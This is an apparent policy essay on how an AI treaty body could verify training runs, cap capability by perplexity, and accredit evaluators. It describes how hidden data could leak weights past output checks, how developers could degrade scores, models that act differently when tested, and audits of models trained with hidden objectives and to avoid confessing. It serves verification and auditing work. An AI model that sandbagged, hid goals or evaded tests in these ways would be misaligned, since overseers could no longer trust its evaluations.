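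But a developer can hide information within any tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token could get past a good check on a model's answers. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the developer controls every answer, but it justifies considerable effort to make exact replay possible.

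### What replay costs

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, divides its record into 100,000 segments, and falsifies 1% of them. If a laboratory replays 300 segments at random, its chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

These segments make up 0.3% of the run, so replaying them takes 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, or about 43 days on 1,000 H100 chips. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the rated speed, and at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second the job would take 17 days. But developers use faster chips to train larger models, so the laboratory would have to keep buying chips just to keep up:

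| Size of the declared run | Useful operations per chip per second | Days on 1,000 chips, one laboratory | Days on 1,000 chips, two laboratories in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 4×10¹⁴ | 43 | 87 |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁵ | 17 | 35 |
| 5×10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁵ | 174 | 347 |

Detection takes far more compute if the developer cheats less often. If 0.1% of segments were false, replaying 300 segments would catch at least one false segment only 26% of the time. Replaying 3,200 would raise this to 96%, but would take 1,000 H100s 463 days.

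If the developer recorded a million shorter segments instead of 100,000, replaying 300 of them would take a tenth as much computation, but the developer would have to save ten times as many snapshots. For a one-terabyte model, even 100,000 snapshots would take up 100,000 terabytes, and real ones would be larger because training software also keeps running averages of past gradients. The secretariat could reduce the storage needed by choosing segments soon after it receives their hashes, so that the developer could delete the snapshots for the rest.

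Having a second laboratory replay the same 300 segments doubles the cost and, if both laboratories are honest, barely raises the chance of catching the developer. For the same money, the second laboratory could replay 300 different segments and raise that chance to 99.8%, but then neither laboratory would be checking the other. The choice depends on whether the secretariat is more worried about the developer or the laboratories.

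If a laboratory falsely claimed that a segment didn't match, any other laboratory could disprove it by replaying that segment, which would take three and a half hours on 1,000 H100s. A laboratory that concealed a mismatch would be harder to catch, because a second laboratory wouldn't know which of the 300 segments to replay.

The secretariat could make cover-ups riskier by adding controls, as the OPCW does. It could slightly alter a few snapshots and see whether the laboratory reports the mismatches. This test would fail if the developer had told the laboratory which segments were false.

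### Runs that nobody declares

Replay cannot reveal an undeclared training run, just as measuring declared plutonium cannot reveal a secret plant.

At a known data centre, inspectors can add up the available chip time and calculate how much of it the declared work accounts for. The run in the example takes about 347 million chip-hours on H100s. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run accounts for about 40% and the developer has to explain the rest.

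This calculation assumes that the chips reach 40% of their rated speed. Baker and colleagues say around 50% is already common in training. If the developer achieved 50% while inspectors assumed 40%, it would finish early and have enough time left for a secret run of about 1.25×10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter the size of the declared one. Inspectors should therefore assume a high efficiency, but an honest developer with less efficient software would then have hours it couldn't account for. Power meters can help, although there is no simple way to work out how fast a chip is computing from the electricity it uses.

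Hidden data centres are harder still, because a secret training run needs electricity, chips and staff but doesn't shed dust that inspectors can collect on a cloth. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer could spread a run over many sites. Baker and colleagues also suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Most of these methods don't involve laboratory work, so a treaty body with excellent laboratories could still miss the worst violations.

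### A limit based on perplexity

An agreement could limit how capable a model is instead of how a developer trains it. In November 2026 leaders of the American AI company OpenAI proposed judging capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models this way. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure and called for shared limits on AI. They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

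To calculate perplexity, an examiner runs a text through the model and records the probability p that it gives to each token that comes next in the text. The average of −ln p is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

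OpenAI measures this on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. This is sensible for internal research, because a model that had already seen the test would score too high, but no outside laboratory can repeat the measurement without the code. On 4 December, Anthropic published losses measured on its own code, so nobody can directly compare the two companies' results.

Testing models on the same text would not be enough to make their scores comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If the first divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,250, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. A treaty that banned any average loss below 0.9 would allow the first model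 and forbid the second. Examiners could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for both models.

Cheating is a bigger problem, because a developer near the limit would want its model to do badly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but set out several drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that developers could change their training, at almost no cost, to make the loss worse without making the model weaker, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

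A crude way to do this would be to make the model's predictions less confident. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 80%, its loss on that token is 0.22. The developer could add a step that lowers that probability to 50% and spreads the remainder over other tokens. The loss would rise to 0.69, but the same token would still be the most likely one. An examiner could find and reverse this change with access to the model, but not from the score alone.

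The treaty would therefore have to specify who holds the test text and who runs the test. A developer that chose the text could pick material its model predicts badly. If the secretariat published the text, developers could train their models to predict it badly. The safest arrangement is probably for the secretariat to keep the text secret and run the test on a secure cluster that prevents the secretariat from copying the model and the developer from reading the text.

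The test takes little computing. For a model with a trillion weights, ten million tokens would take about 14 H100-hours. It is harder to establish that the developer really uses the tested model and that nobody has deliberately lowered its score. For that, the secretariat would need hashes of the weights and probably some training replay.

Even an honestly reported score would miss much of a model's capability, because the proposed measure covers only pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal measure of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model first, 凤凰网 reports.

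Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's internal scores either, but models that anyone can download provide similar evidence. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability of these models at a given perplexity had risen about half as fast as the capability of the best such models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

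Kaplan also argues that a cap would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning would also be harder to verify, since its data cannot be shuffled in advance. Kaplan would track loss, the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

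### Where the comparison with chemistry fails

Anyone who holds a model can make perfect copies that do not decay, so a secretariat could use seven or more laboratories without running out of material. Compute and the need for secrecy would limit how many it could use.

Secrecy may cancel much of this advantage, because a model can be a valuable trade secret or state secret. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and warn that the security features of existing chips may not withstand a determined state. If only one cluster were secure enough, two laboratories might have to take turns using it. A hidden flaw in that cluster could mislead both of them, so matching results would be weaker evidence than they seemed.

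Blind analysis would also be harder, because training code and data contain far more clues to their origin than a swipe does. Very few companies can carry out a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, so an analyst could probably work out whose model it was.

A chemist who finds sarin has found the banned weapon itself, whereas compute and test scores are only indirect measures of danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a developer stayed below a limit on either one doesn't show that the model is safe. Someone has to establish separately that the limit is set at the right level.

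Finally, unlike a chemical, which has the same properties in a laboratory as in the field, a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. A developer could arrange this deliberately. Baker and colleagues describe code that substitutes a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. A model might also learn to respond differently to tests without anyone intending it.

Several laboratories that gave the same test to identical copies of the model could then all get the same misleading answer. Inspectors could make tests harder to recognise by using requests from recorded traffic, but they would have to protect the privacy of the people who wrote those requests. Training replay doesn't depend on the model's answers to test questions, because it repeats the calculations that produced the model. But replay shows only how the developer made the model, so somebody still has to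 test what the model can do.

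## Who could evaluate AI models for a treaty body, and how they could be tested

To test a model for a treaty body, an organisation needs skilled staff, access to the model, enough chips to run it, and enough independence for other governments to believe its results. The AI institutes do fairly well on staff, access and chips. Their independence is weaker, and nobody yet grades their skill the way the OPCW grades the skill of its chemists.

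### The government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best equipped. It lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, somewhat less than half of what the IAEA has budgeted for nuclear verification worldwide in 2026. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before release. But it is part of the British government, and some of its staff came from the prime minister's office and the national security community, so a state that disliked its findings would cite these ties to dispute them.

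The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is housed in NIST, the US standards agency, and has excellent access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

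The institute's independence has looked doubtful this year. The director resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that by November the institute, which it calls "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there altogether. In February NIST (2026) had said that the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions. That is normal for a government agency, but it would be awkward to combine with judging American models on behalf of other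 states.

The European Union's AI Office has more legal authority, because Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which the Office belongs to, evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. The Office also answers to 27 countries instead of one. Singapore's institute has less power, but it has helped lead all three of the joint exercises described below, and its government has no leading AI developer to protect. Japan, Canada, France, South Korea, Australia and Kenya also take part in joint testing.

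These bodies and their British and American counterparts belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. It has ten members, counting the EU (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026), and Britain coordinates it (Digital Watch, *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*).

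China is not a member of the network. It has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presented in 2025 as a coalition of existing research bodies. If an AI treaty included China, the present network would lack the mix of rival countries that makes the OPCW's findings hard to dismiss.

### Private evaluators and the developers themselves

Private evaluators don't answer to any government, but they usually depend on customers. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This is slightly overstated, since the government institutes also test models, but it describes the private market well. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators,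 so that developers would no longer pay their own examiners.

Some private work is for governments. For example, the company Scale published DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, and some state laws name "independent verification organizations", according to *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) by Fathom, a charity that campaigns for such organisations. Daws's *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (2026) reports that New York has set up a public centre at a state university to test advanced systems independently.

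Developers know their models best and have the most compute. They can also test each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on one another's models, with some safeguards eased, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Rivals have a reason to look hard for faults, but if they expect to repeat the exercise, they also have a reason to soften their criticism.

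A treaty body could treat a developer's own results as a declaration and have its secretariat check some of them, as IAEA inspectors do with a plant operator's measurements. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the system cards that companies publish about their models to the extra information that states volunteer to the IAEA.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

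In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same published questions. They chose a model that anyone can download and deliberately easy tests, because they wanted to learn about the testing. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results for school mathematics and for reading comprehension, which included some questions that the text did not answer:

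| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 at first) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In mathematics, the institutes all showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their first results were more than five points apart. They shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and found that the differences came from the software that picks the final answer out of the model's text and from limits on how long the model could reason. After corrections, the gap was 1.6 points.

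The reading test produced a wider gap for a different reason. The Americans spent extra time improving their instructions and let the model reason before it answered, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The British and American scores differ by 9.4 points, which is nearly 19 times their combined margin of error:

√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5

The margins were evidently far too narrow to cover the choices each institute had made. If a treaty had banned models that scored above 80, the American institute would have reported a violation and the other two would not have, even though all three were honest and reasonably competent.

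It is encouraging that specialists from three governments could find the causes within weeks. But they could share everything because the model was public and the result was politically unimportant, and by the time they agreed on the mathematics, their results were no longer independent. The institutes suggested registering their methods in advance, which would let outsiders tell whether a later correction fixed a real error or was made to get a more convenient result.

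### Problems that every institute would share

Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, on testing in different languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third, in 2025, dealt with agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

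Part of the exercise concerned fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models, and the institutes marked the transcripts in the languages their staff knew. Two other AI models also marked the transcripts. Their marks differed from the human ones on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge model and the language, and were usually more lenient. For example, sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which people tended to mark as a failure but some of the judge models marked as a pass.

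Human markers also disagreed with one another on borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Chemists don't have this problem when they test for sarin. A treaty body would have to settle definitions for such cases before testing anyone's model, just as the IAEA's specialists settle how large a measurement error is normal.

For the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models hacking puzzles and varied the settings. Most settings made little difference, and faults in the tests probably mattered more. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts at a set of 79 puzzles, and in 13% of the other's. A capable model might have found a way around many of these faults,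 but every institute that used a faulty puzzle would understate what a model can do.

Evaluators can also get different results by chance. One model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others. If a model solves a puzzle half the time and two evaluators each test it once, they will disagree half the time even if neither makes a mistake. The uncertainty fell little after five attempts, so a few repeated attempts are enough to address the problem here.

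### Finding behaviour that someone has planted

None of these exercises had a known correct answer to compare results with. Researchers can create one by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, and then test whether someone else can discover the misbehavior.

For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that grade AI answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

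Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained models on either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

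The investigator was itself an AI agent, built on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. After a short investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It tried each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools:

| What the investigator could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
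| The same, but the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The same, but the investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| A method meant to push the model's internal workings towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The tools helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also been given the stronger training against confessing.

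In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse than the best tools that only control its input. The team without the weights failed in the earlier experiment, but that is weak evidence that evaluators need the weights. It was only one team, and the other three also had the training data, which may have helped them more than the weights did. The best tools in AuditBench still need more than a public chat window, because the evaluator has to control the exact text that enters the model. This would suit a treaty, because a developer could allow that kind of access on a guarded machine without handing over the weights.

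### A proficiency test for evaluators

These experiments show that someone could build an AI version of the OPCW's test. It might work like this:

1. The organisers make ten copies of a model that anyone can download. They train a different hidden behaviour into seven, and give the other three a similar amount of harmless training so that they do not stand out.
2. They check that each planted behaviour appears much more often than in the original model.
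3. Each evaluator receives the ten copies under random codes and has 15 days, with no list of possible behaviours.
4. For each copy, the evaluator reports one behaviour or none, along with the prompts and answers that support the claim.
5. Another institute runs those prompts on the copy and on the original model, to see whether the claim holds up.

AuditBench needs stricter rules before anyone uses it to grade evaluators. Every model in it had one of 14 problem behaviours, so an investigator could not raise a false alarm, and it did not penalise wrong guesses. An evaluator who knew the 14 behaviours could name any ten and be right 71% of the time without looking at the model. Including copies of the model without these behaviours and allowing only one guess would prevent this.

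A clean copy of a model is harder to make than a clean sample of water, because every model has flaws and even harmless training can add some that the organisers did not intend. If an evaluator reports flattery in a supposedly clean copy and the second institute can reproduce it, the organisers should accept the finding. They should count it as a false alarm only when the evidence doesn't support the finding.

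The OPCW's grades would be too harsh to begin with, since even a B allows only one miss. Suppose an evaluator has a 58% chance of finding each behaviour, the best overall rate in AuditBench, and that the results are independent. Its chance of finding at least six out of seven is:

0.58⁷ + 7 × 0.42 × 0.58⁶ = 13%

The chance would be 76% at the rate of 86.6% that the same tool achieved on its easiest group of models. Human specialists with better models and two weeks to work should do better than a small agent with a limited budget, but nobody knows by how much. The organisers could run some ungraded rounds first, as the OPCW has done for toxins, and set the pass mark once they know what good evaluators can achieve.

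They should also decide in advance to publish the results. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a useful arrangement for a related problem, checking what a data centre's chips are doing. Lucid, a private company, builds the equipment, and a government-funded institute tries to defeat it. Lucid does not see the test plan beforehand, and both have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad.

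### Hidden abilities

A treaty that limits what models can do needs evaluators who can bring out a model's full ability. Organisers can also test evaluators for this skill, using "password-locked" models like those Greenblatt and colleagues built in 2024, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. The organisers can use the password to get the model's true score, then see how close each evaluator gets without it.

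They could grade the results with the formula used in the uranium exercises, which divides the error by an allowed deviation. Suppose the model's true ability in the 2024 reading test was the American score of 82.7, and the allowed deviation was 2 points. Singapore would have scored −2.6, which is questionable, and Britain −4.7, which is unsatisfactory. Both would have underrated the model, which is the more dangerous kind of error because an evaluator who underrates models could pass a dangerous one.

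Greenblatt and colleagues found that a little extra training on good examples often recovered the hidden ability. Evaluators would therefore need permission to train the model as well as question it, and developers may resist this more than testing.

### What an evaluator can be kept from knowing

In a real case, the secretariat would want to hide from evaluators whose model they were testing. It could remove the model's name, pass all messages through its own software and instruct the model to use a false name, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with the fictitious "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". These steps might fool a casual user, but a specialist would probably identify the maker within an hour from the model's style, how it refuses requests and which recent events it can describe.

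The secretariat could more realistically hide which of two models is the real one. It could give the evaluator the submitted model and a control, made by planting a behaviour in a copy of the submitted model. The two would write in the same style. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours with small add-ons to the original weights, so making the control need not be expensive.

The test depends heavily on which behaviour the secretariat plants in the control, which is a copy of the submitted model. Suppose inspectors suspect the model of secret loyalty to its maker's government, but the secretariat plants flattery. Any secret loyalty in the original would also be in the control, but a partisan evaluator could report the flattery, leave out the loyalty in both copies, and pass. If the secretariat plants secret loyalty instead, the evaluator has to report it in the control. If the submitted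 model is also secretly loyal, the evaluator will find the same fault in both copies and must guess which one it can safely clear.

This works better for behaviour than for dangerous abilities. To make a control for skill with biological weapons, the secretariat would have to train a model to have that skill, and it would be reckless to do that to check a laboratory's honesty.

The evaluators with the best access are also the hardest to keep blind. An institute that tested the model before release could identify it by repeating its old questions and seeing which copy gives the same answers. The secretariat could disguise the submitted model with some harmless extra training, but the institute would then not be testing the model that the developer uses. It may be simpler not to send a model to an institute that has already seen it, even though this will sometimes exclude the most experienced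 people.

### Splitting the work

Evaluators with identical copies of a model can still disagree because they used different settings, though not because the sample was uneven. The secretariat could therefore divide an evaluation into two parts. In the first, all evaluators run the same test with the same settings, so a large difference in results means that someone has made a mistake. In the second, each evaluator uses whatever methods it likes to find as much as it can.

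The second part does not need a majority vote. If one evaluator finds a prompt that makes a model help with a forbidden task, the others can check by running the same prompt. If they can repeat the result, it would not matter that two of them had failed to find the prompt on their own. The secretariat could accept any finding that other evaluators reproduce, which would prevent a partisan evaluator from inventing one alone.

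Covering up a true finding would also be difficult, because every evaluator would have to take part. A bigger danger is that honest evaluators all miss the behaviour. If three evaluators each have a 58% chance of finding it, and their chances are independent, all three will miss it 7.4% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because some behaviours are hard for every evaluator to find.

Using different methods should help. In AuditBench, an investigator using ordinary chat found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When the investigator could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. A secretariat that chose evaluators only for their high average scores might choose several that miss the same thing.

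### Is it too early to accredit anyone?

One objection is that no settled methods exist to accredit. The network completed its first guidance on good practice only in July 2026, and in February it was still publishing lists of open questions, as UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. Advice can also change quickly. In the 2025 exercise, doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly improved its results. A year later the British institute warned that low-budget tests may understate a model's hacking ability and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

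A proficiency test avoids part of this problem because it grades what evaluators find, without requiring them all to use the same methods. It would also help to settle the methods by showing which ones succeed. But a good grade is evidence only of skill with planted behaviours. Behaviours that arise by accident may be subtler, and the gap between AuditBench's two planting methods suggests that success with one kind of model may not carry over to another.

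Another objection is that tests become less useful over time. The institutes thought that their 2024 tests were probably already too easy for the best models. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and training data, so AuditBench is good for practice but cannot be used as a secret test. The solution is to write a new test each time, as the OPCW does when it chooses new chemicals. This looks affordable, because planting a behaviour in a model took 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, which other AI models can write.

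Organisers can also keep the answers secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models on exclusive data. Contestants in Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* submit a program that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly, and the organisers run it on responses they have never released. A treaty body could similarly ask evaluators to submit their testing software, at least for the automated part of the work.

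The evaluators' grades would also go out of date. Someone who could audit the models of 2025 may be unable to audit those of 2027. The OPCW can sensibly count a three-year-old grade because sarin has not changed, but an AI designation should probably lapse after a year, and the organisers would have to keep switching to newer models.

### Access that companies can withdraw

The most serious objection is that evaluators who can lose access to a company's models have a reason to avoid offending the company, and foreign evaluators may never get access. The American institute tests models under agreements with the companies, and NIST says it has renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework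 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A better test cannot fix this, so a treaty would have to oblige developers to admit the evaluators that the secretariat chooses, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the Director-General choose the laboratories. The EU's law is a partial precedent, since the Commission's right to evaluate a model does not depend on the developer's goodwill. But the law applies to models on the European market, and a treaty would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally.

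Proficiency testing can start without waiting for any of this. The organisers need a downloadable model, some planted behaviours and willing participants, but not a company's permission. The network could run a first round with its own members and invite Chinese laboratories to take part, or to prepare the models for the next round. Governments would then know something about each other's evaluators before any dispute over a real model.

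## Whether an AI verification body needs its own compute

An evaluator permitted to test a model still needs chips to run it on, and whoever controls those chips may be able to stop the test, copy the model or alter the results. A verification body could own, rent or borrow the chips. It also has to decide where to put them. It could keep its own machines in someone else's building, much as IAEA staff work in a laboratory inside Japan's plant at Rokkasho.

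### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who could switch it off | Who could read the data | Who could alter a result | Who could delay the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster owned by the body | The host country, or members who stopped paying | Corrupt staff, or the host country if it broke in | Corrupt staff, or a supplier that hid something in the chips | The host country, through visas and import permits, and chip suppliers |
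| Rented cloud capacity | The cloud company or its home government | The same two | The cloud company | The cloud company, by serving other customers first |
| Secured room at the inspected data centre | The developer or its government, by cutting the power | The body's staff, while the developer might read the body's secret tests | Either side, if it tampered with the machines unnoticed | The developer or its government, by holding up people at the gate |
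| AI institutes working in parallel | Each government, but only its own institute | Every government whose institute receives the model | Any institute, though the others could contradict it | The slowest institute |
| Small in-house core with a national network | The host country could stop the core, and each government its own facility | The core's staff, and every government that receives the model | A national facility, until the core or another facility repeated the work | Any facility with an essential share of the work |

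A shutdown is a less serious risk than copying, because everyone would notice it. If a developer cut the power to a secured room during a check, the body could report that the developer had obstructed the check. Copying a model may leave no trace, and nobody can undo it once a government has the copy.

Rented capacity is weakest on this point. The cloud company runs the machines, and its home government may be able to give it orders. The company may itself be under inspection. Google, for example, both rents out computing and trains leading models. Recent chips offer confidential computing, which is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading a customer's data. Independent scientists warn in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* that this protection is unlikely to withstand everything a state could try.

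Renting compute is cheap for occasional work. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives the cost of one Nvidia GB200 chip to a large cloud company as $1.86 an hour in July 2026. At that rate, a 17-day training replay on 1,000 chips would cost the company about $760,000, and a customer somewhat more. Renting would be a good way to run tests on models that anyone can download.

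In a secured room, each side could guard against what it fears most. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work for a small cluster away from the developer's site. The same rules would suit a room at the developer's site, where the model would never have to leave the building. The body would supply, secure and operate the chips, while someone the developer trusted would control the space around them, block radio signals, watch the operators and check that nobody left with a storage device.

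### What the body would gain from owning machines

Governments can withdraw computing power that they lend to a verification body. The UK AI Security Institute relies on public computing facilities, and British ministers could give other work priority just when a British company came under suspicion. Member governments could also cut the budget of a body with its own machines, but that would take longer and more of them would have to agree.

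Owning compute would also let the body settle some disputes without help from either side. If an American and a Chinese facility disagreed about whether one segment of a training run matched the record, the body could rerun that segment itself.

Nvidia's current server rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 chips, and NVIDIA says it can train a model with a quarter as many chips as the previous generation. If replay speeds up as much, each chip does about 4×10¹⁵ useful operations a second. For a run of 5×10²⁷ FLOP recorded in 100,000 segments, one rack would repeat a segment in:

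5×10²² / (72 × 4×10¹⁵) = 174,000 seconds, or about two days

So the body could settle such a dispute with one rack, but it would rarely expose a cover-up. If a national facility hid a single mismatch among 300 segments, rechecking 20 segments at random would take the body 40 days and give it a 7% chance of finding the mismatch.

Staff who run their own machines also learn what goes wrong with them. A national facility might blame a mismatch on rounding or a faulty chip, and someone who had never replayed a training run would struggle to judge that explanation. The body would also need machines to make its controls. An in-house laboratory could make some mistakes and still be useful. In the voting model above, it did better than a third national laboratory as long as it was wrong less than about 17% of the time.

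### What 1,000 or 10,000 chips would cost

Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, expects a one-gigawatt data centre full of Vera Rubin machines to cost $47 billion. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the data centre would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each and use $1.3 billion of electricity a year. The hardware would lose six times that amount in value each year, which implies replacing the servers about every four years.

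This comes to $13.2 million a rack, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. The staff costs below assume 40 people for the smaller cluster and 100 for the larger one, at $200,000 each. Covering a single guard post day and night takes about five people, so 40 is not excessive.

| | 1,008 chips (14 racks) | 10,008 chips (139 racks) |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $127 million | $1,265 million |
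| Building, power supply and cooling | $58 million | $572 million |
| **Total to build** | **$185 million** | **$1,837 million** |
| Electricity, per year | $5 million | $51 million |
| Replacing the servers, per year | $31 million | $305 million |
| Staff, per year | $8 million | $20 million |
| **Total per year** | **$44 million** | **$376 million** |

At $1.15 to the euro, modernising the IAEA's safeguards laboratories at Seibersdorf cost about $89 million, and the agency's 2026 budget for nuclear verification is about $197 million. The smaller cluster would cost twice as much to build as the Seibersdorf project, and the equivalent of 22% of the verification budget to run each year. The larger one would cost about 21 times as much to build as the Seibersdorf project, and nearly twice the verification budget to run each year.

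These figures are rough because they come from a site more than 250 times the size of the smaller cluster, and a small, heavily guarded building would probably cost more per rack. Older chips are much cheaper, though. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack and about $4 million for one from the previous generation. Estimates for whole data centres are lower too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, based on GB200 racks.

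Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that a GB200 rack and its share of the building cost $5.9 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). At that price, 14 racks would cost $83 million, slightly less than the Seibersdorf project. The body might also want some older chips, because exact replay requires the type of chip the developer used.

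A cluster of 10,000 chips would be hard to justify. If the replay in the example covered 300 segments, the larger cluster would finish in about four days instead of 43. Members would pay an extra $332 million a year to save 39 days on each replay, and the cluster would probably sit idle for much of the year.

### Suppliers and host countries

No single member could remotely switch off a cluster that the body owned, but a few countries could prevent the body from renewing it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how AI chip production depends on a few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States also restricts exports of AI chips.

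Seibersdorf could keep working, though poorly, with a 28-year-old instrument, but a body that replays training runs would have to buy new hardware from the supplier countries about every four years. The treaty could oblige them to sell, and the body could buy spares early, but a country willing to break the treaty could still refuse.

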